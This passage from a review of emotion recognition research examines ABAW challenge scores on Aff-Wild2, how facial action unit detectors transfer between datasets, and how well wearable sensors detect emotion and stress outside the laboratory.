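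Adding the frames-only behaviour model as a fourth input lowered RAS's test score to 0.567. Sound was weak alone, but with RAS's other method of combining signals, adding it to the face model raised the test score from 0.54 to 0.58, and then adding behaviour raised it to 0.61. HSEmotion's sound-only scores were even lower, with a validation CCC of -0.011 for valence and 0.244 for arousal. Raters can hear whether someone is agitated more easily than whether they are pleased, which may explain why arousal is easier to estimate from a voice.

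### How much training on the target videos restores

The HSEmotion team measured what happens when a system moves from photographs to video. It first took a face network that had learned valence and arousal from AffectNet's photographs and tested it on Aff-Wild2's validation videos without further training. It then kept the network unchanged and trained one new output layer on Aff-Wild2.

| Version | Valence CCC | Arousal CCC | Average |
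|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on photographs only | 0.413 | 0.229 | 0.321 |
| New output layer trained on Aff-Wild2 | 0.469 | 0.538 | 0.503 |
| The same, averaged over neighbouring frames | 0.510 | 0.615 | 0.562 |

The new layer more than doubled the CCC for arousal, so the network must already have extracted much of the relevant information from the faces. Its original output didn't match how the Aff-Wild2 raters used the scale. The two groups of raters may have disagreed about what counts as an active face, which would be a concept shift. People in videos may also be livelier or calmer on average than people in photographs. Averaging over neighbouring frames raised the CCC by another 0.06, because a person's rated emotion changes slowly while the network's output jumps from frame to frame.

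AffectNet's images also come from the internet, so this loss does not measure the difference between laboratory and natural settings. ABAW's results cannot be used to calculate that difference, because the series does not test systems on laboratory recordings. Measuring it would require studio recordings rated by the same experts on the same scale, with the same systems tested on both sets. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether RAS's 0.62 is far below its studio score or close to it.

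The score is well below the limit set by disagreement between raters. That limit is about 0.88 for four raters who agree only as well as Aff-Wild's annotators did on valence.

Aff-Wild2 contains only videos that people chose to upload, so a system's score on it does not predict its score on footage from an office or a car, which is mostly uneventful.

### Why systems miss anger and fear

Macro F1 gives each of the eight expression categories the same weight, although 512,262 frames are labelled "other" and only 19,830 are labelled "fear". At 30 frames per second, that is almost five hours of "other" and 11 minutes of "fear", divided among the training, validation and test sets. A few people probably account for most of the "fear" frames, so the score for that category depends heavily on who they are.

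The organisers describe the expression dataset as having 2,624,160 annotated frames, but the eight categories add up to 1,504,436, or 57% of them. The smaller total fits better with Savchenko and Tsypliakova's counts of 585,317 labelled training frames and 280,532 labelled validation frames. Subtracting those counts from it leaves about 640,000 frames for the 230 test videos, or roughly 2,800 per video, which is similar to the training set's 2,400. The larger total would leave about 7,600 per test video. The remaining 1.1 million frames apparently have no usable category. If these are the frames that the experts found hard to classify, the scores overstate how well a system would do on a complete video.

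Huynh, Nguyen and Kim (2026), in *The Circumplex Degeneracy Behind the Rare-Class Limit in Affect Recognition*, argue that having too few training examples, the usual explanation for poor scores on rare categories, isn't the main problem. They trained a system on still frames selected from Aff-Wild2, sampling rare expressions more often to compensate, and measured F1 for each category on the validation set.

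| Category | Labelled frames in the full dataset | F1 on the selected validation frames |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 512,262 | 0.33 |
| Neutral | 468,069 | 0.39 |
| Happiness | 245,031 | 0.44 |
| Sadness | 130,128 | 0.30 |
| Surprise | 68,077 | 0.18 |
| Anger | 36,627 | 0.11 |
| Disgust | 24,412 | 0.44 |
| Fear | 19,830 | 0.11 |

Disgust is nearly as rare as fear but is tied for the highest F1, so rarity alone cannot explain the low scores for anger and fear. Huynh and colleagues point out that raters gave angry and fearful faces almost the same valence and arousal. The average positions of anger and fear are 0.054 apart on the valence-arousal plane, while those of anger and happiness are 1.142 apart.

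They then tried to make the system separate the two emotions, first by adding a training penalty that was larger when the system confused emotions far apart on the plane. This raised the macro F1 from 0.288 to 0.297. An equal penalty for every mistake raised it to 0.299, so the gain came from having some extra penalty, not from taking the emotions' positions into account.

Huynh and colleagues then added information about facial movements to the penalty, because angry people tend to lower their brows and fearful people tend to raise them. The new penalty treated anger and fear as clearly different, but the F1 for anger was 0.078, compared with 0.107 without any extra penalty. Two methods designed for unbalanced data didn't solve the problem for both categories either. The researchers conclude that the network's internal description of a face doesn't distinguish anger from neighbouring emotions,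 and that changing the penalties can't supply the missing information.

This is good evidence against simple reweighting, at least for the networks tested, but weaker evidence about the cause. The system used single frames without sound, and angry and frightened voices may be easier to tell apart than angry and frightened faces. The experts could also have used the rest of the video to choose a label that is not apparent from one frame.

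The two categories strongly affect the ranking. Raising both F1 scores from 0.1 to 0.4 would add 0.075 to the macro F1, slightly more than the gap between first and fourth place in 2026. A system with an F1 of 0.6 on the other six categories and 0.1 on these two would have a macro F1 of 0.475.

### The combined challenge in 2026

In the main challenge of the 11th edition, systems predict valence and arousal, expressions and action units together. The data are about 221,000 still images selected from Aff-Wild2 (ABAW, 2026). The score is the sum of the average CCC, the macro F1 for expressions and the average F1 for action units, so a perfect system would score 3. The organisers' baseline scored 0.45 on the validation set.

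Competing teams reached much higher validation scores. Saha, Rashid and colleagues (2026) report a total of 1.730 in *AffectFuse*, made up of 0.660 for valence and arousal, 0.510 for expressions and 0.561 for action units. Sun and Gao (2026) report 1.634 in *Task-Specific Feature Fusion Method for Multi-Task Affective Behavior Analysis*, with 0.672, 0.422 and 0.540 for the same three tasks. They also wrote the winning entry in the tenth edition's expression challenge.

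Combining the tasks helps with expressions. Saha and colleagues' expression score rose from 0.448 to 0.484 when the system could also use features it had learned for action units and valence. The rules of the separate challenges forbid this, and the images and scoring set also differ, so a macro F1 of 0.51 here does not show an improvement on the 0.391 that won the tenth edition.

The validation scores are probably too high as well, because Saha and colleagues used them to choose between versions of their system. They started from a simple version that scored 1.453, tried many changes, and kept the best-scoring version for each task. They also chose the adjustment for each expression and the threshold for each action unit on the validation set.

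Validation scores in the combined challenge can be well above test scores. In the seventh edition, in 2024, the organisers evaluated this task on a private test set, according to *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* (2026). Netease won with a system that learned each task separately before learning them together. The system scored 1.791 on validation, according to Huynh and colleagues, but 1.529 on the leaderboard, according to *AffectFlow-DINO*. A fall of the same proportion would take AffectFuse from 1.730 to about 1.48. The 2026 entries may lose more or less than that, but their validation scores do not show that they have overtaken the 2024 winner.

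## Action unit detection across datasets

Action units should transfer between datasets better than emotion labels because they describe facial movements rather than feelings. A smile is coded as AU12 whether it follows a joke or a reprimand, so concept shift should be rare. Differences in the kinds of images and in how often each action unit occurs could still cause errors.

Georgiou and colleagues call action units a "transferable mid-level representation" that developers reuse when they train other face systems. *AULLM++* (2026), which describes a detector for very faint and brief movements, adds the argument that facial muscles and their dependencies stay much the same across ethnicities and environments.

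*Decoupled Doubly Contrastive Learning for Cross Domain Facial Action Unit Detection* (2025) points out that labelling is error-prone because many action units change the face only slightly. In *What's in a face*, software measured weaker action units in untrained participants than in trained actors for all six basic emotions, and the difference was largest for surprise and joy. Face shape also matters. *Infant AFAR* reports that detectors trained on infants scored 8% to 15% higher on recordings of infants than detectors trained on adults.

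### ABAW's results on twelve action units

The ABAW challenge on action units uses 542 Aff-Wild2 videos of 438 people and follows the same rules as the valence-arousal and expression challenges. The table gives the average F1 on the hidden test set.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.560 | 0.51 |
| Second | 0.494 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0.488 | None above the baseline |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.365 | 0.365 |

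Netease's absence again explains the fall in the winning score. Without its 2024 entry, the best score would have risen from 0.494 in 2024 to 0.51 in 2026. HSEmotion scored 0.488 in 2024 and 0.49 in 2026. However, only two teams beat the baseline in 2026, compared with seven in the ranking that Kollias and colleagues published in 2024.

These scores are higher than the 0.391 that won the 2026 expression challenge, but that does not mean action units are easier to detect. Flagging every action unit in every frame would score about 0.28 if the test videos have the same base rates as the whole dataset, while always answering "other" in the expression challenge would score 0.06.

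Some of the twelve action units are also much more common than others. Kollias and colleagues count 1,596,055 frames with AU25 (parted lips), or 61% of the total, and 61,500 with AU24 (pressed lips), or 2%. Flagging every frame would give an F1 of 0.76 for AU25 and 0.05 for AU24. Each action unit counts equally towards the average F1, so a team can raise its average considerably by detecting a few rare movements well. HSEmotion, for example, chose a separate decision threshold for each action unit.

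The organisers combined manual coding with software to produce the labels. Where software supplied the label, the score measures agreement between two programs, so a system scores higher if it makes the same mistakes as the labelling software.

### How much the choice of test people matters

Most research on action units uses laboratory recordings that human coders have labelled. These datasets contain few people, so a detector's score depends on who is in the test group. Hinduja and colleagues measured this by reshuffling the people in BP4D+ into three groups four times, while keeping the networks, the training settings and the threshold of 0.5 the same.

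Moving people between groups changed how often action units appeared. AU24 was present in 2.6% of the frames in one test group and 5.5% in another, and the rate for AU12 ranged from 53% to 63%. ResNet50's F1 ranged from 0.104 to 0.317 for AU24 but only from 0.892 to 0.924 for AU10 (the upper lip raiser), which is present in most frames. Two other networks showed the same pattern, so the instability comes mainly from the data.

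For each action unit, the researchers multiplied the standard deviation of F1 across test groups by 1.96, which gives a 95% margin:

| Action unit | Average F1 | 95% margin for F1 | 95% margin for AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU10, upper lip raiser | 0.904 | ±0.020 | ±0.023 |
| AU12, lip corner puller | 0.894 | ±0.032 | ±0.017 |
| AU1, inner brow raiser | 0.454 | ±0.111 | ±0.038 |
| AU24, lip pressor | 0.213 | ±0.156 | ±0.068 |
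| Average of all twelve margins | | ±0.065 | ±0.034 |

With five groups instead of three, the average margin for F1 grew to ±0.099, because each test group contained fewer people.

Hinduja and colleagues compare 17 published methods whose average F1 scores span only 0.041. They conclude from this narrow range that much of the ranking could come from the choice of test people. But the ±0.065 margin applies to a typical action unit, not to the average over all twelve. If the twelve scores varied independently, the margin of their average would be about ±0.023, and it would reach ±0.065 only if they all rose and fell together. The difference between the best and worst methods may therefore be real, although the usual gain of 0.01 or 0.02 falls within even the smaller margin.

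Another weakness of the comparison is that Hinduja and colleagues list all 17 scores as results on BP4D+, while *Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* (2026) gives at least four of them as results on the older BP4D. That dataset has only 41 people and different base rates, so its margin may be larger or smaller. These problems don't cast doubt on the long-term progress, because early neural networks scored in the mid-0.5s and recent ones score in the mid-0.6s, a gain that exceeds even the wider margin.

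### Training on four datasets and testing on the fifth

A leave-one-dataset-out test uses the whole of an unseen dataset as the test set, so researchers don't have to choose which people to test on. Hinduja and colleagues ran this test on five datasets: BP4D, BP4D+, DISFA (laboratory recordings of 27 people), GFT (unscripted conversations among groups of three strangers) and the UNBC archive of people with shoulder pain. They trained a ResNet50 with extra components on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, using each dataset as the test set once. One of these components randomly alters the network's internal description of each image during training, to imitate a change of camera or lighting. The threshold stayed at 0.5, and nothing from the test dataset influenced the training.

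The datasets differ greatly in how often each action unit occurs. For some of the units, the table gives the share of frames in which coders marked the unit as present. It includes Aff-Wild2 for comparison.

| | BP4D | BP4D+ | DISFA | GFT | UNBC | Aff-Wild2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4, brow lowerer | 20% | 6% | 19% | 4% | 2% | 15% |
| AU6, cheek raiser | 46% | 50% | 15% | 29% | 12% | 24% |
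| AU7, lid tightener | 55% | 66% | – | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| AU10, upper lip raiser | 59% | 65% | – | 32% | 1% | 33% |
| AU12, lip corner puller | 56% | 58% | 24% | 26% | 14% | 23% |
| AU24, lip pressor | 15% | 4% | – | 12% | – | 2% |

The movements involved in smiling are about twice as common in BP4D and BP4D+ as in the other datasets, partly because BP4D's coders coded the most expressive seconds. AU6, AU7, AU10 and AU12 have almost the same base rates in GFT's conversations as in Aff-Wild2's YouTube videos.

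The next table shows the average published F1 score for each test dataset. The last column shows the F1 score, calculated from the base rates, that a detector would get by flagging every action unit in every frame.

| Test dataset | Action units averaged | Average F1 | F1 if every frame is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP4D | 12 | 0.613 | 0.480 |
| BP4D+ | 12 | 0.569 | 0.413 |
| DISFA | 7 | 0.463 | 0.212 |
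| GFT | 12 | 0.325 | 0.344 |
| UNBC | 5 | 0.252 | 0.130 |

On BP4D+, the detector did nearly as well as one trained on BP4D+ itself, which averaged 0.602 in the tests with reshuffled groups, though the two networks were not identical. BP4D+ is the successor to BP4D and was made by many of the same researchers. When either dataset was the test set, the other was in the training data.

The most worrying result is on GFT, a dataset of conversations between strangers, where the detector's average F1 was slightly lower than that of a detector that flags every frame. The tested detector still did well on the most common signs of smiling, with an F1 of 0.769 for AU12 and 0.742 for AU6. But it scored 0.084 for AU14, the dimpler, while flagging every frame would have scored 0.69. Since coders marked AU14 in 53% of the frames, a score that low means the detector must have missed most of the frames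 with AU14.

#### A wrong threshold or a worse ranking

A detector's F1 can fall on a new dataset because the action unit's base rate is lower, because the threshold no longer suits the data, or because the detector is worse at telling frames with the action unit from frames without it. Only the last of these lowers AUC. For AU6, F1 dropped from 0.848 on BP4D+ to 0.419 on UNBC, while AUC dropped from 0.931 to 0.837.

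Much of the loss in F1 comes from differences in how often an action unit appears in each dataset. A detector that found 85% of the frames with a raised cheek and falsely flagged 15% of the others would have an F1 of 0.85 on BP4D+, about what Hinduja and colleagues measured. With the same two rates, its F1 on UNBC would be 0.57, because far fewer frames there contain a raised cheek.

The remaining drop in F1 from 0.57 to 0.42 fits the lower AUC. As AUC falls from 0.931 to 0.837, the share of pairs of frames, one with AU6 and one without, that the detector orders wrongly more than doubles, from about 7% to about 16%. If the detector's scores for frames with and without AU6 form two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.837 allows a recall of 76% with false alarms on 24% of the frames without AU6, which would give an F1 of 0.42 on UNBC. Under the same assumption, the best threshold would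 raise F1 only to about 0.47. A new threshold would therefore recover little of the loss for AU6, because most of it comes from the lower base rate and the rest from worse ranking.

For other action units, the threshold causes more of the drop in performance. The researchers compared each score on the test dataset with the average score on the training datasets. For AU7, F1 fell by 0.386 on average but AUC fell by only 0.027, so the detector still ranked the frames almost as well as on the training datasets. For AU14, AUC fell by 0.119, the largest fall among the twelve action units, so the detector lost some of its ability to recognise the movement.

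Hinduja and colleagues recalculated these changes 1,000 times with random samples of the participants to check that a few unusual people had not caused them. The change in F1 was statistically reliable in every transfer for AU6, AU7, AU10 and AU17 (the chin raiser). The change in AUC was reliable in 60% of the transfers for AU6 and in none for AU17.

The study tested only one model, so it cannot show whether another design would transfer better. It also used only five datasets, two of them closely related. Researchers made the recordings in all five, and Aff-Wild2 was not included. The results therefore show how well detectors perform on recordings from a new study, which is probably an easier test than internet video.

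### From the laboratory to YouTube

An older experiment did include Aff-Wild2. In *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems for Analyzing Cross-Domain Facial Expression*, Namba, Sato and colleagues (2021) ran three ready-made programs, the free research tools OpenFace and AFAR and the commercial FaceReader, on the GFT conversations, 30 Aff-Wild2 clips and DISFA+, in which nine young adults posed emotions. AFAR was trained only on an extended version of BP4D+, while OpenFace was trained on several datasets.

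The three test sets have different lists of action units, so their overall averages are not quite comparable. The table gives the average AUC for the six action units that coders marked in all three: AU1, AU2, AU4, AU6, AU12 and AU15.

| Program | Posed (DISFA+) | YouTube (Aff-Wild2) | Conversation (GFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| AFAR | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| FaceReader | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

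OpenFace and AFAR did better on posed faces than on the others, and AFAR's advantage over guessing was half as large on YouTube as on posed faces. Namba and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the dataset for either program and took this as evidence that both generalise. That is weak evidence, because the test treated each action unit as one observation and had only six to thirteen per dataset, too few to detect a moderate loss reliably. OpenFace also had an advantage on the posed faces, because their dataset, DISFA+, extends one of its training datasets. FaceReader did not do better on posed faces, but its AUC there was barely better than guessing, so it could not fall much on the other datasets.

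OpenFace detected AU25 (parted lips) with an AUC of 0.94 on posed faces but 0.54, close to chance, on Aff-Wild2. Parted lips are among the easiest movements to see, so the drop probably reflects different rules for labelling a talking mouth as well as harder images. If so, differences in coding rules have caused the concept shift that action units were supposed to avoid.

For AU14, the three programs had an average AUC of 0.58 on GFT, consistent with the poor result in the leave-one-dataset-out test five years later. Namba and colleagues suggest that AU14 and AU23, the lip tightener, are hard to detect because they involve facial tension more than visible movement.

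### Do action units transfer better than expressions?

Onal Ertugrul, Cohn and colleagues (2019) had already found, in *Cross-domain AU Detection*, that moving to another dataset reduced performance more on GFT than on an expanded BP4D+. In *Crossing Domains for AU Coding*, Onal Ertugrul, Cohn and colleagues (2020) tested transfer among four datasets, including GFT, DISFA and the UNBC archive. Performance fell in most cases, often below the level that behavioural research needs. When the researchers covered parts of the face to see which ones a detector relied on, they found that it relied less precisely on the right region in an unfamiliar dataset. Jeffrey Cohn co-authored both studies and the 2026 leave-one-dataset-out test, so the three are not fully independent.

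*Bidirectional Learning of Facial Action Units and Expressions via Structured Semantic Mapping* directly compares action units with expression categories, using two networks of the same design. One was trained on BP4D's action units and tested on the five that BP4D shares with DISFA. The other was trained on expressions in DFEW's film clips and tested on FERV39K, another video collection with the same seven categories. The reported drop in performance was much larger for expressions, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of changing datasets from the difficulty of the new test set, and FERV39K is hard even for a network trained on it.

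A fairer measure compares each result with that of the same kind of network trained on the test dataset. For expressions, the table uses average recall over the seven categories.

| Network | Task and test dataset | Trained on the test dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task only | Five action units, DISFA (F1) | 67.3% | 46.5% |
| One task only | Expressions, FERV39K (average recall) | 41.1% | 29.9% |
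| Both tasks, with descriptions | Five action units, DISFA (F1) | 70.5% | 67.1% |
| Both tasks, with descriptions | Expressions, FERV39K (average recall) | 43.2% | 32.1% |

The networks trained on one task kept 69% of their score on action units and 73% on expressions, so action units had no advantage. The four-point difference means little because F1 and recall are different scales.

The network in the last two rows learned both tasks together and also received written descriptions of the movements, such as "cheek raiser, lip corner puller". It kept 95% of its score on action units but only 74% on expressions. Training on both tasks without the descriptions had already raised the transferred action unit score from 46.5% to 59.4%, so much of the improvement probably came from the thousands of additional film faces. The researchers used a single random seed, and BP4D and DISFA are both laboratory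 datasets, so the result shows only that action units can transfer very well between two laboratories when the training data is varied enough.

Detectors transfer less well between datasets when the facial movements are fainter. *AU-LLM* (2025) tested a detector on micro-expressions, slight movements that last a fraction of a second. The detector had an F1 of 49.9% when trained on CASME II and tested on SAMM, and 52.8% in the opposite direction. An earlier network scored 36.5% and 46.1% on the same two tests, and 31.5% in one of the six transfers reported in *AULLM++*. All of these tests count only the action units that the two datasets share, so missing labels cannot explain the low scores.

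## Emotion from wearable body sensors in daily life

A wristband keeps recording when a person turns away from a camera, and a pulse is harder to fake than a polite smile. Shu, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *A Review of Emotion Recognition Using Physiological Signals*, count the difficulty of faking body signals as one of their main advantages, since the nerves that control them are largely involuntary. The same nerves also respond to climbing stairs, drinking coffee and being in a warm room, which researchers can prevent in a laboratory but not in daily life.

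### What the sensors record

Heart rate sensors come in two common forms. An electrocardiogram (ECG) picks up the heart's electrical activity through electrodes, usually on the chest. Most wristbands use photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin. Each heartbeat pushes blood into the tissue, which then absorbs more light. Software finds the beats in the resulting wave and calculates heart rate and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between one beat and the next. According to *Toward Emotion Recognition From Physiological Signals in the Wild* (Larradet, Niewiadomski and colleagues, 2020), a review of data collection outside the laboratory, PPG is easier to wear than a chest ECG but less precise and very sensitive to movement.

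Sweat helps the skin carry electricity, and skin conductance sensors measure how well it does so. In *A real-world dataset of group emotion experiences based on physiological data*, Bota, Brito and colleagues (2024) explain that only the sympathetic nervous system, the "fight-or-flight" branch, controls the sweat glands involved. Heart rate also depends on the calming parasympathetic branch, so skin conductance is the more direct measure of arousal.

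Skin temperature varies with blood flow near the surface. Fear can cool the fingers by narrowing their blood vessels, but the effect of emotion on skin temperature is inconsistent. Shu and colleagues list one study in which amusement lowered finger temperature and another in which it made no difference.

None of the three signals indicates valence well. Bota and colleagues cite a review that found heart rate rose in anger, anxiety and fear, but also in happiness and joy.

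In daily life, heart rate, sweating and breathing often change for reasons other than emotion. Exercise speeds up the heart and makes people sweat. Heat widens blood vessels in the skin and causes sweating, and caffeine can change heart rate. Speaking alters breathing, and the heart speeds up and slows down slightly with each breath, so a long phone call can change heart rate variability even if it provokes no emotion. Wilhelm and Grossman (2010), in *Emotions beyond the laboratory*, add the presence of other people, mental work, food and the time of day to the things that can mask an emotion.

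Someone furious at a parking ticket and someone who has just run for a bus may therefore produce the same recording with different correct labels, another case of concept shift. An accelerometer, a motion sensor in most wristbands, can help by showing that the second person was running. It can't detect that someone has drunk coffee or is on a hot train, so Larradet and colleagues recommend that participants report such things, although every extra question makes people less willing to follow the protocol.

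### Labels from a clock and labels from a phone

In a typical laboratory study, the participant is seated and researchers label the recording by the timing of the tasks or stimuli. *Cross Dataset Analysis for Generalizability of HRV-Based Stress Detection Models* follows a common pattern. Its 74 volunteers relaxed for 15 minutes, did stressful tasks for 20 and recovered for 10. Other researchers use film clips to induce particular emotions. Either way, they know when the stimulus started and ended, so every second of the recording has a label.

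Labels based on an experiment's schedule can be wrong about how a person feels, however. *Efficient methods for acute stress detection using heart rate variability data* reports the anxiety scores of seven people before and after two standard stressors. After the Trier test, which centres on public speaking and mental arithmetic, six of the seven scores rose, by 9 to 39 points. After the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, no score rose by more than one point, and two fell, by 7 and 16. The researchers stopped counting the Stroop sessions as stressful. Using the scheduled labels would have trained a system to recognise calm people as stressed.

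Ethics committees also tend to let researchers induce only mild negative emotions, as Larradet and colleagues point out, so the laboratory data used to train a system may include no recordings of a person in a rage.

In a daily-life study, participants wear the sensors for days, and a phone prompts them to report how they feel. *Ambulatory Assessment* (Conner and Mehl, 2015) describes four to eight randomly timed prompts a day as typical. In one early stress study, however, phones prompted people about 25 times a day.

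### Errors of timing and recall

Skin conductance changes within about one to five seconds of an event, and an emotion may be over within minutes. If a woman loses her temper on a call at 10:10 and her phone prompts her to report her emotions at noon, the researchers have to decide which minutes of her recording to label as angry. If they choose badly, they could label her walk to lunch as angry instead of the call.

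In *Out of the Lab and into the Fray*, Healey, Nachman and colleagues recorded 19 people for five days, collecting about 900 hours of data. Their results depended heavily on this choice of time window. They recognised 85% of high- and low-energy emotions, a figure reviews often repeat, but only among events whose timing and quality the raters agreed on, whereas a working system would also have to handle the other events.

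Prompts also leave most of the day unlabelled. If six daily reports each describe the previous five minutes, they cover half an hour, or about 3% of a 16-hour day.

People can report on longer periods, but then memory interferes. Conner and Mehl describe strong evidence that, as the delay grows, reports reflect people's beliefs about themselves more than their experiences, and become more alike within a culture. In an antidepressant trial, patients who recorded their symptoms daily showed changes earlier than patients who looked back over a week. Prompting people more often would shorten the delay, but Larradet and colleagues warn that it soon becomes a nuisance and the answers get worse. They therefore consider regular prompts better suited to moods, which last for hours, than to emotions.

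Self-reports can also be wrong for reasons other than poor memory. People may not admit that they were scared, or may misread the scale. Healey's participants marked their feelings on a map of valence and arousal, and some thought the centre meant no arousal when it meant a medium amount.

To try to avoid both kinds of error, Bota and colleagues recorded more than 190 people at 31 film screenings in a university room. Afterwards, software picked out 20-second stretches in which a viewer's skin conductance had jumped, and replayed those scenes while the viewer rated them. The timing is exact and the replay helps people remember. But the method works only where researchers can replay the event, and scenes that moved a viewer without making them sweat get no label.

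### Stress in the laboratory and stress at home

Reviews often cite Wilhelm and Grossman for the finding that real stress raises the heart rate more than laboratory stress does. Larradet and colleagues describe it as a comparison between induced stress and real events such as watching a soccer game. According to Conner and Mehl, the example concerned a single participant, whose heart rate hardly rose during the laboratory protocol but rose sharply that afternoon while watching a match at home. One person can show that such a difference is possible, but not how common it is. Conner and Mehl also describe the opposite pattern in patients whose blood pressure is high at the doctor's and normal at home.

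*Stadium fever measured* (Heeren, 2026) describes a much larger football study, published in 2026, in which researchers at Bielefeld University used smartwatches to monitor 229 Arminia Bielefeld fans over twelve weeks that included the 2025 German cup final. The fans' average stress level was 41% higher on the day of the final than on days without a match, according to Scimex's *That high-stakes football game really is putting stress on your heart*. Fans in the stadium reacted more strongly than those watching on television.

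These are averages for a day that everyone expected to be exciting, and the watch's "stress" measure covers hope and joy as well as dread. AlphaGalileo's version of *Stadium fever measured* adds that alcohol raised heart rate by 5.3% on average and that 65% of the stadium spectators drank, compared with half of all the fans surveyed. People in a stadium presumably also stand, jump and sing more than people watching at home, which could raise their heart rate further. Smartwatches can clearly register a cup final, but detecting an unexpected bad fifteen minutes on an ordinary day is much harder.

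On more ordinary days the link is weaker. Larradet and colleagues describe a study that followed 32 people for 24 hours and found a significant relation between heart rate and emotional state only in a small group who were more anxious and angry and had higher blood pressure. They also describe an experiment in which the heart rate variability of 33 people during laboratory tests strongly predicted their reactions to a first skydive. Laboratory measurements may therefore be quite good at identifying people who react strongly, even if they are a poor basis for labelling a person's emotion at a given moment.

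### What recent exercise does to a trained system

Larradet's review reports that systems built on laboratory data recognised only 17% to 45% of emotions in real-life settings, and attributes this result to an experiment by Xu and colleagues. Heinisch, Anderson and David (2018), who reused data from that experiment in *Angry or Climbing Stairs?*, describe it as a test of the after-effects of physical activity. Systems trained on unaffected recordings scored about 20% on recordings that contained those after-effects. The low scores are therefore evidence about exercise and should not be read as the accuracy of wearables in daily life. When Heinisch and colleagues merged the two kinds of recording, accuracy was as high as 96%, so the signals still carried information that the original training had not prepared the systems to use.

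Heinisch and colleagues then ran their own test, in which 18 people listened to neutral, pleasantly exciting and unpleasantly exciting sounds. In one part, the participants stayed seated. In another, they sat, stood, walked and used the stairs as they listened. Classifiers trained on recordings from the first part and tested on those from the second scored between 35% and 50% with all the available measurements. Guessing would give 33%. With a few measurements that the researchers had selected after a preliminary analysis, the classifiers scored between 56% and 67%.

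The higher scores may overstate how well the classifiers recognized emotion. The sounds came in the same order in both parts of the experiment, so a slow drift in skin temperature could have helped the classifiers tell the sounds apart. Each decision also used at most 0.6 seconds of data, which rarely contains a whole heartbeat, so the classifiers can't have relied on heart rate.

Heinisch and colleagues cite an experiment in which the accuracy of a stress detector trained on people at rest fell by 14% when it was used during exhausting activity. The researchers who ran the experiment added a step that first identified the activity and then applied a stress detector trained for it, which reached about 88% accuracy across 20 people. This method works for activities the developers anticipated.

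### Stress detectors that left the laboratory

Researchers have tested stress detectors outside the laboratory more often than detectors of particular emotions. Plarre, Raij and colleagues (2011), in *Continuous inference of psychological stress from sensory measurements*, trained two models on data from 21 people exposed to mental, physical and social stressors. The first detected whether the body was showing a stress response, with 90% accuracy. The second estimated how stressed people felt by accumulating the first model's results and gradually reducing their weight, because people go on feeling stressed after the body has calmed down. Its output had a median correlation of 0.72 with participants' own ratings in the laboratory, and a correlation of 0.71 in a two-day field study of 17 people.

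The field correlation of 0.71 is almost the same as the laboratory correlation of 0.72, but it compares average ratings, apparently one for each person. It therefore shows that the model could identify which people were more stressed overall, but not whether it could detect when a person was stressed. With 17 averages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.35 to 0.89. Larradet and colleagues list the two correlations as accuracies of 72% and 71%, which makes them look comparable to actual accuracy results, although correlation and accuracy measure different things.

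*cStress* (Hovsepian, al'Absi and colleagues, 2015) tested whether a chest band that measured heart activity and breathing could detect stress at individual moments. The system was trained on 21 people in a laboratory. In another laboratory study, of 26 new people, it detected 89% of stressful periods and mistook 5% of calm periods for stress, which would be 92% accuracy if the two were equally common. Over a week in the daily lives of 20 people, it matched 72% of their individual self-reports. The loss in accuracy may therefore be around 20 points, but some of it must come from the self-reports, which are a less reliable record of when people were stressed than a laboratory schedule.

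Even with its laboratory error rates, a stress detector would raise many false alarms in daily life. If a man is awake for 16 hours and stressed for one of them, it would correctly flag about 53 minutes of stress and wrongly flag about 45 minutes of calm. Climbing stairs or drinking coffee could cause further mistakes.

High accuracy in the field needs careful interpretation for the same reason. One system in Larradet's review reached 92% accuracy on five people over 55 days, but if those people reported stress only 8% of the time, a system that never detected stress would have been just as accurate.

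*How Laboratory Experiments Can Be Exploited for Monitoring Stress* (2020) found that stress detectors trained in the laboratory did significantly better in daily life than detectors trained on daily-life data. Larradet and colleagues give the best result as 74%, from 14 people over a week. The researchers attribute the difference to the subjectivity of the self-reports. Daily-life recordings are closer to the conditions in which the detectors are used, but a system can't learn much from them if the labels are bad, and in this study the quality of the labels seems to have mattered more.

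Teams in MOSAIC, a large American government programme, tried to infer positive and negative feelings, stress and anxiety from sensors that people wore at work and while travelling. Bota and colleagues report that no team met the targets and that accuracy was near zero. This figure is presumably a correlation, since guessing between labels would score higher. Participants rated their feelings only once a day, so the teams had to match many hours of changing signals to a single answer.

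Moving from the laboratory to daily life also changes the sensors, for example to a wristwatch. *Evaluating the reproducibility of physiological stress detection models* (2020) examined changes in equipment separately from changes in setting, with 90 people from four controlled studies and two types of sensor. The researchers built models on one study and tested them on the others, so the stressor, the people and the equipment could change while the setting stayed controlled. Amin, Mishra and colleagues (2025) examined the same question with a Garmin watch in *Extending Stress Detection Reproducibility to Consumer Wearable Sensors*, comparing it with research-grade devices. They note that most studies still use a single dataset and rarely check whether a model works on other data.

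Recent papers still raise the basic objections. *Stress can be detected during emotion-evoking smartphone use*, a pilot study from 2025, lists smoking, alcohol, medication and physical activity among the things that distort bodily measures of stress, and says the measures may not be specific to stress. *A Comparison of Self-Reports and Unobtrusive Multimodal Measures of Stress*, from August 2026, describes mixed evidence on whether automatic stress detection is feasible, and notes that most studies use tasks, such as the Stroop test, that hardly resemble stress in real life.

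### Learning each person's baseline

Supporters of field data reasonably argue that people differ too much for a general model to work well, and that weeks of recordings would let a system learn what is normal for one wearer. *Stress Monitoring Using Wearable Sensors* notes that one person's normal heart rate can be the same as another's stressed heart rate. Larradet and colleagues add that a personal model needs fresh data from time to time because bodies change with age and fitness, and that a film clip loses its effect once someone has seen it. Daily life can supply fresh data because it keeps producing new events.

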